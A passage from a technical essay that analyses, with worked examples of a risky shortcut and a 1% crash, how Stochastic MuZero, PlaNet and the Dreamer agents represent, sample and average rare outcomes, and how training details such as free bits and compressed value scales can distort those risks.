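Eventually a simulation may draw the crash code and add a separate decision node for the crash, with a value of −300. If another simulation draws the same code, it can try an action there, and the policy network will favor calling the ambulance. The node for a safe trip has its own policy and statistics, so the search can plan to drive on after a safe trip and call for help after a crash.

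This makes the shortcut the better choice, at 6.9 against 4 for the detour. A planner that had to fix both actions in advance would value "shortcut, drive on" at −0.1 and "shortcut, call an ambulance" at

$$0.99 \times (-10) + 0.01 \times (-300) = -12.9,$$

so it would take the detour. In this example, a model that represents the crash separately makes the agent more willing to risk it, because the planner can count on the ambulance. That is correct for an agent that maximises expected return.

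Chance nodes can also make an agent more careful. In the rare-grizzly version of FuzzyBear, having a separate code for each bear makes the planner include the penalty for running away, so the agent stays at home.

Rezende and colleagues reached the same answer by recording the agent's intended action, but that helps distinguish the two cases only if the agent had reacted to the bear. The encoder takes the observation of the bear as input, so it could distinguish them even in recordings of agents that acted at random.

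A chance code can also affect the model's later predictions. In the brake-fault example, the state after a safe first trip can record that the car is sound, so the model can assign a lower probability to a crash on the next trip. According to Schrittwieser's post, the method can handle partially observed environments. But the model is trained on only five steps at a time, so it gets little training in retaining a fact over a longer imagined sequence.

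### How a correct estimate can get lost

At the original fork, where the trip ends after one choice, chance nodes bring no benefit and can do harm. A well-trained MuZero model values the shortcut at −0.1 in every simulation. Stochastic MuZero starts with the same number when it adds the chance node, but later simulations replace this estimate with random draws. If the next 99 draws are all safe, the average is

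$$\frac{-0.1 + 99 \times 10}{100} = 9.9,$$

and the shortcut looks better than the detour. The first estimate was right, but it now counts for only one part in a hundred. Only a long enough search would reliably come back to −0.1.

The way the search compares actions is another weakness. The pseudocode rescales average results to between 0 and 1 before it adds the exploration bonus. Unless the designer sets fixed bounds, the scale runs from the lowest to the highest average of any node in the tree. Suppose the loss of 1,000 appears as the predicted value of the crash state, for instance because the damage is only counted later. Once the search visits that state, the scale covers 1,010 points, and the difference of 4.1 between the detour and the shortcut shrinks to about 0.004.

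The exploration bonus is much larger than that. With two actions, equal priors and 100 simulations, it is about 0.12 for each action. The number of visits to each action then depends mostly on the policy network's priors, and the agent uses these visit counts to choose its action. With a prior of 55% for the shortcut, the shortcut gets about 54 of the 100 visits, even if the search has sampled the crash and averaged it correctly. Further training could slowly correct this, because the policy network learns from the visits and each search shifts them slightly towards the better action.

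### Scores in 2048

The main single-player test in Antonoglou and colleagues' 2022 paper was 2048, a puzzle on a four-by-four grid. The player slides all the tiles in one direction, equal tiles merge, and each merger scores the number on the merged tile. The game then adds a tile to a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. The slide is deterministic, so the board after it is the afterstate. At most 15 cells are empty at that point, and each can receive either of two tiles, so the 32 codes are just enough to cover the maximum of 30 outcomes.

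The agent searched with 100 simulations per move and, according to Guei, scored about 510,000 points on average. HyperAI, an aggregator whose figures are only a rough guide, lists rounded scores of 300,000 for the deterministic MuZero, 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero, and 500,000 for an AlphaZero agent that had a simulator of the game. Schrittwieser's post also reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero, and Synced's *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2022) describes its performance across the tests as similar to or better than AlphaZero's.

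The near tie with AlphaZero is the most informative comparison, because it suggests that the learned model cost the agent little compared with the real rules. Schrittwieser's post goes further and claims better performance than earlier agents that had a simulator. Guei's comparison doesn't support this for all of them:

| Program | Search during play | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MuZero, $10^{10}$ training states | about 100 simulations | about 250,000 |
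| Stochastic MuZero, $10^{11}$ training states | about 100 simulations | about 510,000 |
| Jaśkowski's program (2018), which knows the rules | 1 second | 609,104 |
| Guei's program, which knows the rules | 6 moves deep | 625,377 |

The last two programs store values in large lookup tables and use expectimax with the exact probabilities of the new tiles. The programs searched for different lengths of time, so the table doesn't show which method learns best. Guei suspects that Stochastic MuZero fell behind partly because it trained on fewer states and partly because it explores less effectively.

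Guei and colleagues then combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to improve the policy even when each search has few simulations. At the root, Gumbel MuZero adds random noise to the policy network's scores, keeps the few actions with the highest totals, and divides the simulations among them. In longer searches, it eliminates the weaker actions in rounds. In training runs with two to four simulations per move, ordinary Stochastic MuZero failed to learn, but the combined program learned well. With 50 simulations, the two performed about equally.

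The combined program trained on $10^{10}$ states with only three simulations per move. It averaged 359,721 points when it also played with three simulations, and 394,645 when it played with 50. Stochastic MuZero had reached about 250,000 after the same number of training states, with 100 simulations per move.

The combined program learned better with two to four simulations per move in training than with 16 or 50. Guei saw a similar effect with ordinary tree search and suspects that the game's randomness causes it, but has not confirmed this.

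### Backgammon and Go

For backgammon, the published configuration uses 1,600 simulations per move. The opponent was GNUbg, an established backgammon program, at its Grandmaster setting. GNUbg looks three moves ahead, with about 20 legal moves and 21 possible rolls at each move, and searches several million positions on average. Stochastic MuZero outperformed it with a much smaller search, and played better with more simulations. This suggests that a good value network can make up for a sparse sample of dice rolls, at least in backgammon.

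Go, a deterministic game, served as a control. Stochastic MuZero played it as well as standard MuZero, so adding afterstates and chance nodes did not appear to weaken play.

Antonoglou and colleagues also inspected the model's learned distributions. In Go, nearly all the probability went to a single code, although 32 were available. In backgammon, the model used 21 codes, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. The model wasn't given the number of possible outcomes in either game, so this is good evidence that the codes track real chance events. The count doesn't show that the probabilities are right, though. A double such as 6–6 has a probability of 1/36 and a mixed roll such as 6–5 has 1/18, so a model could find all 21 rolls and still give them the wrong probabilities.

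None of these tests involves a rare catastrophe like the one on the shortcut. Go has no chance events. In backgammon, even the least likely roll has a probability of 2.8%. The agents played single games without the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes, so the worst possible result was −3. The pseudocode also contains a configuration for Leduc poker, a simplified card game with small fixed bets.

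The game 2048 comes closest to having rare disasters. If ten cells are empty, the probability that a 4 appears in one particular cell is 1%, and on a crowded board an unlucky tile can end a game that would have earned many more points. But the player keeps the points already scored, and no event has a negative reward. The average score also doesn't show whether the agent took unnecessary risks with unlikely tiles.

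### Later uses

Researchers have since made the method easier to reuse. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark and software toolkit for MuZero-style agents, describes extensions that include Stochastic MuZero. OpenDILab's *Source code for lzero.model.stochastic_muzero_model* has a chance encoder and a setting for the number of chance codes, which the designer must choose before training.

In *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, a close relative of Stochastic MuZero that combines afterstates and chance nodes with Gumbel AlphaZero's short searches. In this puzzle, the player chooses one of a few visible blocks, places it on an eight-by-eight grid, and gets a point for each completed line. A random block then replaces the one used. The researchers varied the rules and measured each version's difficulty by the agent's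 average reward.

With three blocks to choose from, as in the classic rules, the agent averaged 6,544 points, close to the cap of 6,750. With two blocks it averaged 4,126, and with one block only 39. Showing the player some of the upcoming blocks also made the game easier, but by less. An agent with several blocks has other options if an awkward one arrives, and a preview reveals some of what would otherwise be random. The score of 39 may mean that the one-block game is almost unplayable, or that the agent's search handled it badly. The study can't separate these explanations because it measures difficulty by the same agent's scores.

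*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Stochastic MuZero as the extension of MuZero for random environments. It mentions wireless networks as a possible use, because their users move around and packet behaviour is uncertain. A wireless network could have many more possible events at each step than a board game.

### Too many outcomes, too few simulations

A codebook of 32 entries is enough for every roll in backgammon and every new tile in 2048. On a real road, there are countless possible next observations. If there are more relevant outcomes than codes, some outcomes must share a code, and the dynamics function returns a single next state for all of them. If the crash shares a code with a heavy traffic jam, the model is again deterministic for those two events and can learn only a mixture of them. The large loss pushes the encoder to separate them, but the crash appears in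 very few training examples. A designer can add codes, but each one then gets fewer examples.

More codes also make the tree wider. Rezende and colleagues had already noted that chance nodes add branches and make the search shallower. In 2048, four slides with up to 30 possible new tiles each give up to 120 results after a single turn, more than the 100 simulations available. In backgammon, 20 moves and 21 rolls give 420. The policy network directs the search towards promising moves, so it doesn't have to visit every outcome, but each outcome gets only a few visits. Chance nodes also use up simulations. Each simulation adds one node, so looking a full turn ahead takes two simulations, one for the afterstate and one for the next state, while MuZero needs only one.

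The random draws do not depend on how bad an outcome is. Ozair and colleagues' adversarial search could look for replies that hurt the agent, but Stochastic MuZero visits the crash on about 1% of its draws whether the loss is 10 or 10,000. This keeps the average unbiased but leaves very few simulations for working out what to do after a crash. If the search draws the crash code only once, it adds the crash node but tries no action there, so it relies on the value network's estimate for a situation that was rare in its training data.

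Even a search that explores the crash thoroughly averages the results, as MuZero's does. In the ambulance example, the crash has its own node further down the tree, but at the root the search compares the detour only with the average of 6.9. A designer might want the agent to avoid a 1% risk of losing 300 even if that lowered its expected return. The tree contains the information needed to do this, but Stochastic MuZero's selection rule does not use it.

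## Dreamer's distributions over latent states

Stochastic MuZero runs a new search before every move, so a 1% outcome may turn up once in a search or not at all. The Dreamer agents instead learn a stochastic model, generate imagined runs with it, and train a policy on those runs in advance. When they act, they only apply the policy. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports that DreamerV2, the second agent in the series, trained on 468 billion imagined states. With that many draws, a 1% outcome is unlikely to be missing by chance. It matters more whether the model gives the outcome the right probability and how the training uses the draws.

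### A memory and a sampled latent

The model in the first three Dreamers comes from PlaNet, an earlier agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, call it a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). It splits the latent state into a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a sampled part $z_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

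A recurrent network $f$ computes the memory from the previous memory, the previous sample and the action. The model has two distributions over the sampled part. The posterior $q$ depends on the new observation $x_t$, so it can reflect what has just happened. The prior $p$ has to predict the sample from the memory alone. The agent uses the posterior when it acts or learns from recordings, and the prior when it imagines.

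$h_t$ resembles an afterstate in Stochastic MuZero, and $z_t$ resembles a chance code. At the fork, $h_t$ records that the car has turned onto the shortcut, and the prior should assign a total probability of 1% to the latents that represent a crash. The sampled latent then feeds into the next memory, so an imagined crash can persist in later steps. A hidden brake fault can persist in the same way if the network learns to store it.

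Further networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, to estimate whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation. The basic training loss adds up the errors of these predictions and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and grows as the prior gets worse at predicting draws from the posterior. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Minimising it moves the prior towards the posterior and discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable detail in the latent.

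Suppose one latent value stands for a crash and another for a safe trip, and the posterior always puts all its probability on the one that happened. If the prior gives the crash a probability $\rho$, the divergence is $-\ln\rho$ after a crash and $-\ln(1-\rho)$ after a safe trip. The average divergence equals Stochastic MuZero's chance loss, which is lowest when $\rho$ is the true 1%, so the basic form of Dreamer's loss trains the prior towards correct probabilities.

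Minimizing the divergence moves the prior and the posterior towards each other. Early in training the prior is poor, and moving the posterior towards it would make the latents worse. DreamerV2 therefore weights the prior's adjustment by 0.8 and the posterior's by 0.2. This technique, KL balancing, improved the score on 44 of 55 Atari games and lowered it on six.

### PlaNet without randomness, and without memory

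Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet's full model with a purely deterministic recurrent network and a purely stochastic model on six control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, and the full model did best. A purely stochastic model passes all its information through random draws at every step, which makes it hard to retain any of it for long. The model could in theory learn to set the variance of some coordinates to zero, but training may not find that solution.

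Removing the randomness did even more harm. Hafner and colleagues report that "the agent does not learn without it". They suggest that the tasks look random to the agent because one image doesn't reveal the full starting state, such as how fast a limb is moving. The noise might also add a safety margin, because a plan has to work under slightly different conditions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. TD-MPC controls similar simulated bodies with a deterministic model, so the result may depend on how PlaNet trains and plans.

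PlaNet's planner handles rare outcomes badly even with a perfect model. At each step it generates 1,000 candidate action sequences and scores each one on a single sampled run. It keeps the best 100, generates new candidates similar to those, and repeats this ten times. Suppose half of the first 1,000 candidates take the shortcut. About 495 of them score 10 and about five crash, while the detours all score 4. The best 100 are therefore all shortcuts that happened not to crash. Even if the shortcut crashed half the time, about 250 runs without a crash would be enough to fill the top 100. Hafner and colleagues found one run per sequence sufficient for their control tasks, where the planner benefits more from comparing many sequences than from running each one several times.

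### From Gaussians to categories

PlaNet and the first Dreamer use a Gaussian distribution for the sampled latent, with a predicted mean and standard deviation for each coordinate. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it fits two separate outcomes poorly. On the icy bend described earlier, the car always slides into a ditch, at −1 or 1 with equal probability. If the posterior is narrow, the Gaussian prior that minimises the average divergence matches the real outcomes' mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Its density peaks in the middle of the road, and about 38% of its draws put the car less than halfway to either ditch.

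For a rare disaster the mismatch is worse. If the car slides right into a ditch at position 1 on 1% of trips and otherwise stays at 0, the best Gaussian has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The ditch is about ten standard deviations from the mean, and fewer than one draw in a million gets even halfway there. In general, an outcome with probability $p$ lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean, so rarer outcomes lie further out. This model is stochastic and its mean and variance are correct, but in practice its samples never include the disaster.

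The encoder can reduce the problem by arranging the latents differently. For instance, the later networks could treat every draw more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean as a crash, which would give crashes a probability of 1%. But because the posterior is also Gaussian, it can't cover the safe region evenly and stop exactly at that boundary, so some overlap or distortion is hard to avoid.

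DreamerV2 replaces the Gaussian coordinates with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 classes. A categorical prior can give one class 99% probability and another 1%, without placing any probability between them. Hafner and colleagues point out that a mixture of categorical distributions is again categorical, so the prior can match the average of all the posteriors exactly, whereas a Gaussian prior can't match a mixture of Gaussians.

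The categorical version scored higher than the Gaussian version on 42 Atari games, lower on eight, and within 5% on the other five. Hafner and colleagues say they don't know why. They suggest that categorical variables may represent separate outcomes better, suit abrupt changes in the games, such as entering a new room, and be easier to train, and that sparse codes may generalise better. The comparison therefore supports using categories in Atari, but it isn't direct evidence that Gaussians had been blurring rare events.

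### Many variables and one crash

The exact match holds for each categorical variable separately. The prior draws the variables independently, given the memory, which makes imagination fast. Suppose that the encoder marks a crash by changing two variables together, and that this happens on 1% of trips. A prior with the right probability for each variable changes both on only 0.01% of its draws. On about 2% it changes just one, producing a combination that never occurred in the recordings. The reward network may or may not treat such a state as a crash.

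The KL term discourages this, because marking the same event in two variables instead of one doubles the average divergence from 0.056 to 0.112 nats. It therefore encourages the encoder to use a single variable, or to keep the latents predictable in some other way. DreamerV3's justification for drawing its latents independently is this pressure, although another feature of its loss can remove it.

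The latent state also has to encode the disaster. Stochastic MuZero learns its codes from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies, while Dreamer's latents depend mostly on reconstructing the image. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping DreamerV2's latents, performance fell on 51 of 55 games. Stopping the reward loss from shaping them hurt performance on 22 games and helped on 15. A crash that fills the camera image should therefore be easy to encode, but a small warning light might not be. DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the model failed to represent the ball because it occupies a single pixel.

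If the latent doesn't distinguish a crash from a safe trip, the reward network can still learn their average reward, −0.1. Dreamer then treats the shortcut as MuZero does. It can still choose the detour, but it can't practise what to do after a crash.

### Training a policy on imagined runs

PlaNet plans at every step instead of using a policy network. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which trains a policy to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards in trajectories predicted by its world model. DreamerV3 takes the same approach and uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes it in full, and *Nature* published a later version in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

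Each imagined run starts from a state in the agent's recorded experience. A policy network, the actor, draws an action from its probabilities. The model updates its memory and draws the next latent from the prior, and the actor chooses again. After 15 steps, a second network, the critic, estimates the value of everything that would follow. The program combines predicted rewards and critic values into an estimated return $R_t$, and trains the actor with a loss whose main term is

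$$-\big(R_t - v(s_t)\big)\,\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $v(s_t)$ is the critic's value for the state and $\pi$ is the actor's policy. The difference in brackets is called the advantage. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. DreamerV3 also rescales the advantage, which can weaken the effect of an extreme loss.

Suppose the actor currently takes the shortcut half the time. The state at the fork then has a value of 1.95. A safe trip by the shortcut has an advantage of 8.05, and a crash has one of about −1,002. The average for the shortcut is

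$$0.99 \times 8.05 - 0.01 \times 1{,}001.95 \approx -2.05,$$

and the detour's advantage is 2.05. If a training batch contains 100 imagined shortcuts, there is a 37% chance that none of them crashes, and the update then favours the shortcut. Over many batches, the crashes outweigh these updates and the actor learns to take the detour.

Dreamer's training therefore samples random outcomes and then averages their returns. DreamerV3's critic predicts a distribution of returns, but the program uses only its mean. In the version of the fork where the disaster carries a penalty of 500, the actor would learn to take the shortcut, even though it had encountered the crash many times in imagined trajectories.

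The actor chooses each action after the model has drawn the latent, so it acts closed-loop in imagination. In the rare-grizzly forest, its imagined visits would include the penalty for running away, so it would learn to stay at home. This assumes the prior has learned the 1% risk of a grizzly. Two details of DreamerV3 affect such probabilities.

### A floor under every class

DreamerV3 mixes every categorical distribution in the encoder and the prior with 1% of a uniform distribution. If a variable has $C$ classes, each class has a probability of

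$$0.99 \times \text{network output} + \frac{0.01}{C},$$

so no probability can fall to zero. This keeps the divergence finite. With 32 classes, the floor is about 0.0003, and a prior at the floor has a divergence of about 8 nats when the outcome occurs. Hafner and colleagues introduced the mixing because they had seen occasional spikes in the KL loss.

The number of classes depends on the model's size. It is 32 for a model with 50 million parameters, but 64 for the default model with 200 million, which halves the floor to about 0.00016.

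The floor is too low to keep a 1% outcome at its true probability. If the network gives the crash zero probability, the prior still produces one crash in 3,200 imagined trips, about a thirtieth of the true rate of one in 100. The shortcut's estimated value is then about 9.7, and the agent takes it. The critic can still learn something about what follows a crash from the few that are imagined.

If an event's true probability is one in a million, the same floor overstates the risk by a factor of about 300. The mixing doesn't distort the probabilities of outcomes more common than the floor, because the network can adjust its own output to compensate. For a true rate of 1%, it learns to output about 0.98%.

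### Free bits

The second detail has a larger effect. DreamerV3 stops training the prior whenever its divergence from the posterior is already below 1 nat:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\big)$$

Below the threshold the loss is constant, so it has no gradient. This allowance, known as free bits, prevents the model from making its latents trivially easy to predict but less informative about the observation. DreamerV3 applies the same threshold to the loss that makes the encoder's latents more predictable, so below 1 nat that loss also stops pushing the encoder to mark a crash only once. PlaNet already had a similar allowance of 3 nats.

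The effect on rare outcomes depends on whether the program applies the threshold before or after averaging. In the equations published by Hafner and colleagues, the maximum is inside the sum over time steps, so each step has its own threshold. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.categorical_kl_terms*, a documentation page for a re-implementation, the reference code first sums the divergence over all the categorical variables, so the threshold of 1 nat per step applies to the whole latent rather than to each variable separately.

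Return to the case where the only uncertainty is whether the car crashes. A safe trip gives a divergence of $-\ln(1-\rho)$, which stays below 1 nat until $\rho$ exceeds 63%. Until then, safe trips don't train the prior at all. A crash gives $-\ln\rho$, which is above 1 nat whenever $\rho$ is below 37%. So crashes raise the predicted probability, and safe trips do nothing to lower it. The average loss is now

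$$0.99\max\big(1, -\ln(1-\rho)\big) + 0.01\max\big(1, -\ln\rho\big).$$

The expected clipped loss equals 1 when the prior gives the crash any probability $\rho$ between 37% and 63%, and 1.036 when $\rho$ is the true 1%. A prior that starts below 37% would therefore rise to 37% and stop there, giving the crash 37 times its true probability.

In practice, other things are unpredictable at the same step, such as the traffic or the movement of leaves. Their divergence uses up part of the allowance. The more of it they use, the sooner safe trips begin to push the crash probability down:

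| Divergence from everything else at that step | Crash probability after training (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 37% |
| 0.8 nats | 18% |
| 0.9 nats | 9.5% |
| 1 nat or more | 1% |

These figures follow from the published loss for an idealised model whose posterior is certain and which has enough data. They aren't measurements of a trained DreamerV3. In a visually busy environment, the total divergence may exceed 1 nat on most steps, in which case the distortion would disappear. The distortion should be largest in quiet, predictable surroundings with one rare hazard, much like an empty mountain road.

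If the program averaged the divergence over many trips before applying the threshold, the bias would go the other way. A prior at the floor of 0.0003 would have an average divergence of only about 0.08 nats, far below the threshold of 1, so the loss would never correct it and the predicted probability of a crash could stay near zero. Someone re-implementing the agent could make this change without noticing. Implementations do differ. Another page of the PyTorch documentation describes free bits as a minimum for each categorical variable. If this rule were applied at each step, the crash variable would have its own allowance and could settle at 37% however busy the surroundings were.

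Over-predicting rare outcomes can make the agent too cautious or too willing to take risks, because the loss function does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. At the original fork, the agent would still correctly take the detour. With a loss of 500, it would switch to the detour once the predicted risk exceeded 1.2%, although the shortcut is better on average. Now suppose a gamble yields a reward of 500 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses 10, for a true expected value of −4.9. If the model predicts the jackpot at 9.5%, the gamble appears to be worth about 38, and the agent takes it. A dangerous manoeuvre that rarely succeeds could look attractive for the same reason.

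DreamerV3's results suggest that these distortions didn't severely hurt its performance on standard benchmarks. It outperformed MuZero on Atari with sticky actions, where the simulator randomly repeats the agent's previous action. It also did well on BSuite, a set of small tests that includes random rewards. In experiments that removed one technique at a time, the KL part of the loss contributed the most to performance. But sticky actions are frequent events with mostly small consequences, and an average score would barely change if the model got the probability of a rare event wrong.

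### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM with a much larger Transformer. Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and uses continuous latents again. It generates each latent state from random noise in four steps, rather than predicting a single Gaussian.

During training, the program mixes a real latent $x_1$ with Gaussian noise $x_0$, in proportions set by a signal level $\tau$:

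$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

The network learns to recover $x_1$ from the mixture. To generate a new latent, it starts with pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and moves step by step towards its own prediction. Different noise can lead to entirely separate results. For example, the 1% of noise draws furthest to one side could all end in a crash and the rest in a safe trip, so the model can represent both outcomes without categories.

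The averaging problem returns if the model takes too few steps. Pure noise contains no information about what happened, so the best prediction under squared error is the mean of all possible outcomes, and a single large step would produce that mean. Many small steps gradually move the mixture toward one outcome. Dreamer 4 trains its larger steps to end where two smaller steps would have ended. In an early version of the model, cutting the number of steps from 64 to 4 worsened FVD, a measure of video quality where lower is better, from 306 to 875. With the training for larger steps, the 4-step FVD was 329.

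The training loss also gives pure noise a tenth of the weight of a clean latent, because there is little to learn from noise beyond the mean. This weighting wouldn't change the best prediction at any signal level if the network had unlimited capacity. In a real network, it might make the early steps somewhat less accurate, and those steps may largely determine whether the model generates a crash or a safe trip.

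Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself. To strengthen the signal, half of the sequences in its later training were ones in which the player completed a task. Hafner and colleagues trained the model's dynamics only on the other half, a uniform sample, "to avoid optimistic generations". In the fork example, if crashes prevent the agent from completing its task, the successful sequences contain no crashes. Training the dynamics on both halves would then lower the apparent risk from 1% to 0.5%, below the 0.6% at which the agent switches to the shortcut.

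Dreamer 4 also changed the policy training to use only the sign of each advantage, so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate the others. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and gives the two groups equal total weight. This still works at the original fork, because the detour always has a positive advantage there and the negative group consists entirely of crashes on the shortcut.

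A small change to the detour breaks it. Suppose the detour yields 0 or 8 points with equal probability, which leaves its average at 4. If the actor takes each route half the time, the shortcut accounts for 66% of the positive group and 2% of the negative group, so training favours the shortcut. This continues until the actor takes the shortcut on about 98% of trips, even though the shortcut is still worse by 4.1 points on average. By then the critic's value for the fork has fallen to 0, so a detour that yields nothing no longer falls below it.

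The size of the loss still matters through the critic, which keeps learning average returns. If the loss from a crash were 100,000, the same calculation would end with the policy taking the shortcut on about 0.4% of trips. The calculation assumes an accurate critic and leaves out a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded players' behaviour. That penalty could help or harm, depending on how those players drove.

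Dreamer 4 also starts only one imagined run from each recorded situation, while earlier Dreamers could start several. It therefore never compares a crash with a safe trip from exactly the same starting point, and relies on the critic to average over similar situations. Its model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so its predictions can omit a hazard that went out of view earlier than that.

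The agent collected a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes, which no earlier agent had done from recordings alone. Human players also tried 16 tasks inside the model's simulation and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. To check the accuracy of individual predictions, Hafner and colleagues compared generated video with the real recording, using two measures of image similarity. FVD compares overall statistics of generated and real video.

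None of these measures tests whether an outcome that the model imagines on 1% of runs also happens 1% of the time. A model that never imagined the crash would still match the recording on 99 trips out of 100. Zidan and colleagues list fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems, along with prediction errors that compound over long imagined runs. A direct test would compare how often an outcome occurs in the model and in reality from the same starting situations. Imagined runs are easy to generate, but distinguishing a real risk of 1% from one of 0.5% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 real trips, and about 16 of them would end in a crash.

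## How rare outcomes disappear from stochastic models and searches

A stochastic model can represent a 1% chance of a crash separately from a safe trip, but the crash can still disappear before the agent decides. A loss that penalises spread can push the crash's probability to zero, and free bits can leave that probability wrong by a large factor. Even without these problems, the training data may contain no crash, the model may merge the crash with something more common, or the search may never sample it. The figures for the shortcut below are illustrative calculations, not measurements of trained agents.

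### A hundred trips without a crash

Suppose the agent has taken the shortcut 100 times. With a true risk of 1%, the probability that it has never crashed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If it has never crashed, a table of counts values the shortcut at 10, as in the earlier example with 30 trips. One crash would bring the value down to −0.1, so the agent chooses wrongly only if its records contain no crashes. With 1,000 recorded trips, it still takes the shortcut if five or fewer ended in a crash, which has a probability of about 7%.

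A neural network might do better by generalising from crashes on similar roads. But it might also forget a danger it had learned, because agents often train only on recent experience. In Mononofu's pseudocode for 2048, the memory holds 125,000 recorded sequences and drops the oldest when full. An agent that has learned to avoid the shortcut records no new crashes there, so the old ones eventually leave its training data. MuZero's Atari version partly makes up for the shortage of crashes by replaying a situation more often if the search's value differed widely from the recorded return. It then gives those examples less weight to correct for the extra replays, so crashes appear in more training batches without raising the learned risk.

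Testing a model before use can miss the same events. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, analysed world models that a language model writes as program code. The designer accepts such a model if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions. If an event occurs in a fraction $r$ of runs, the probability that it appears in none of $N$ independent runs is $(1-r)^N$. Testing on the data used to write the model can't reveal an event missing from those data, but testing on a separate sample might. With 100 runs for writing the model and another 100 for testing it, a crash that occurs in 1% of runs is absent from both samples with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

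One of Aguilar Martín's experiments uses a simulated cart that can go left to a small reward or right towards a larger one. A wall blocks the way to the larger reward. Depending on the wall's position, between 0.24% and 32% of runs with random actions touch it. At the rarest rate, there is a 79% chance that none of 100 test runs would touch the wall. Aguilar Martín gave a planner a model that was exact except that it lacked the wall. At every wall position, the planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode and kept it there, losing almost all the reward it could have earned.

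An agent that moved at random rarely hit the wall, but the planner hit it every time, because the model left out the wall and going right therefore looked best. A crash that happens on 1% of trips along a shortcut is less dangerous in this respect, since an agent that always takes the shortcut still crashes on only 1% of its trips.

Language models then wrote the programs from recorded runs. In the cart task and a similar pendulum task, every sample without a contact led to an accepted program that lacked the obstacle. When the sample included contacts, GPT-5.x wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 cases. But when the obstacle was a region in a plane, which is slightly more complicated than a simple barrier, none of the 156 programs written from samples with contacts recovered it.

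These models were code. Neural networks usually change more gradually, which may make their gaps easier to find. Aguilar Martín proves that if neither the environment nor the model can change faster than a rate $L$, and they differ by $\eta$ at one point, then they differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of $(\eta-\varepsilon)/2L$. The error therefore can't be confined to an arbitrarily small region, so a test has a better chance of finding it. The result doesn't cover the wall, which stops the cart abruptly, and it may not cover many real accidents for the same reason.

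### Sharing a code with heavy traffic

A model with too few chance codes may have to merge crashes with another outcome, even if the data contain many crashes. Ozair and colleagues note that using fewer codes loses information but may yield more abstract representations. The training loss determines which information the model loses first.

Suppose a model has only two codes for three outcomes: light traffic (50%), heavy traffic (49%) and a crash (1%). Two of them have to share. If the model learns by reconstructing observations with squared error, merging two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $q$ adds an average error of

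$$\frac{pq}{p+q}\,d^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two observations. If light and heavy traffic are a distance of 1 apart, merging them adds about 0.25. Merging the crash with heavy traffic adds about $0.01\,d^2$. The crash gets its own code only if it looks about five times as different from heavy traffic as light traffic does. A pile-up in front of the camera might, but a burst tyre might not.

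In Stochastic MuZero, the large loss in a crash favours giving the crash a separate code, as long as training uses a squared error on the original scale. For Atari, MuZero instead divides the range of values into buckets and trains the network to predict the probability of each bucket. If the three outcomes fall into different buckets, merging light and heavy traffic adds 0.69 nats to the training loss, while merging heavy traffic with the crash adds only 0.05. These figures don't depend on the amount lost in the crash, so merging a crash that loses 100,000 adds no more to the training loss than merging one that loses 1,000. Other parts of the training loss could still lead the model to separate the crash, for example if it requires a different next action.

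Many models have far more capacity than this. In the maze experiments, Ozair and colleagues used 32 codes at every step, each from its own list of 512. The model therefore had enough combinations to assign one to almost any crash. But training may not use them for rare events, because reconstructing common scenes slightly better may reduce the average error by more.

### Averaging compressed values

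MuZero's Atari version predicts rewards and values on a compressed scale:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big) + 0.001\,x$$

(The published formula has the last term inside the brackets, which changes the result below only from 7.9 to 8.0.) The network predicts probabilities for 601 buckets, one for each whole number from −300 to 300 on this scale. The program averages the buckets and converts the result back to an ordinary value. This is exact for an action with only one possible outcome. When an action has several possible outcomes, the method has the same weakness as the compressed targets in 2048, and a rare large loss can almost disappear.

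The first version of DreamerV3 does the same with a stronger compression, $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which Hafner and colleagues call symlog. The table shows how each method evaluates the shortcut if the network has learned the exact probabilities.

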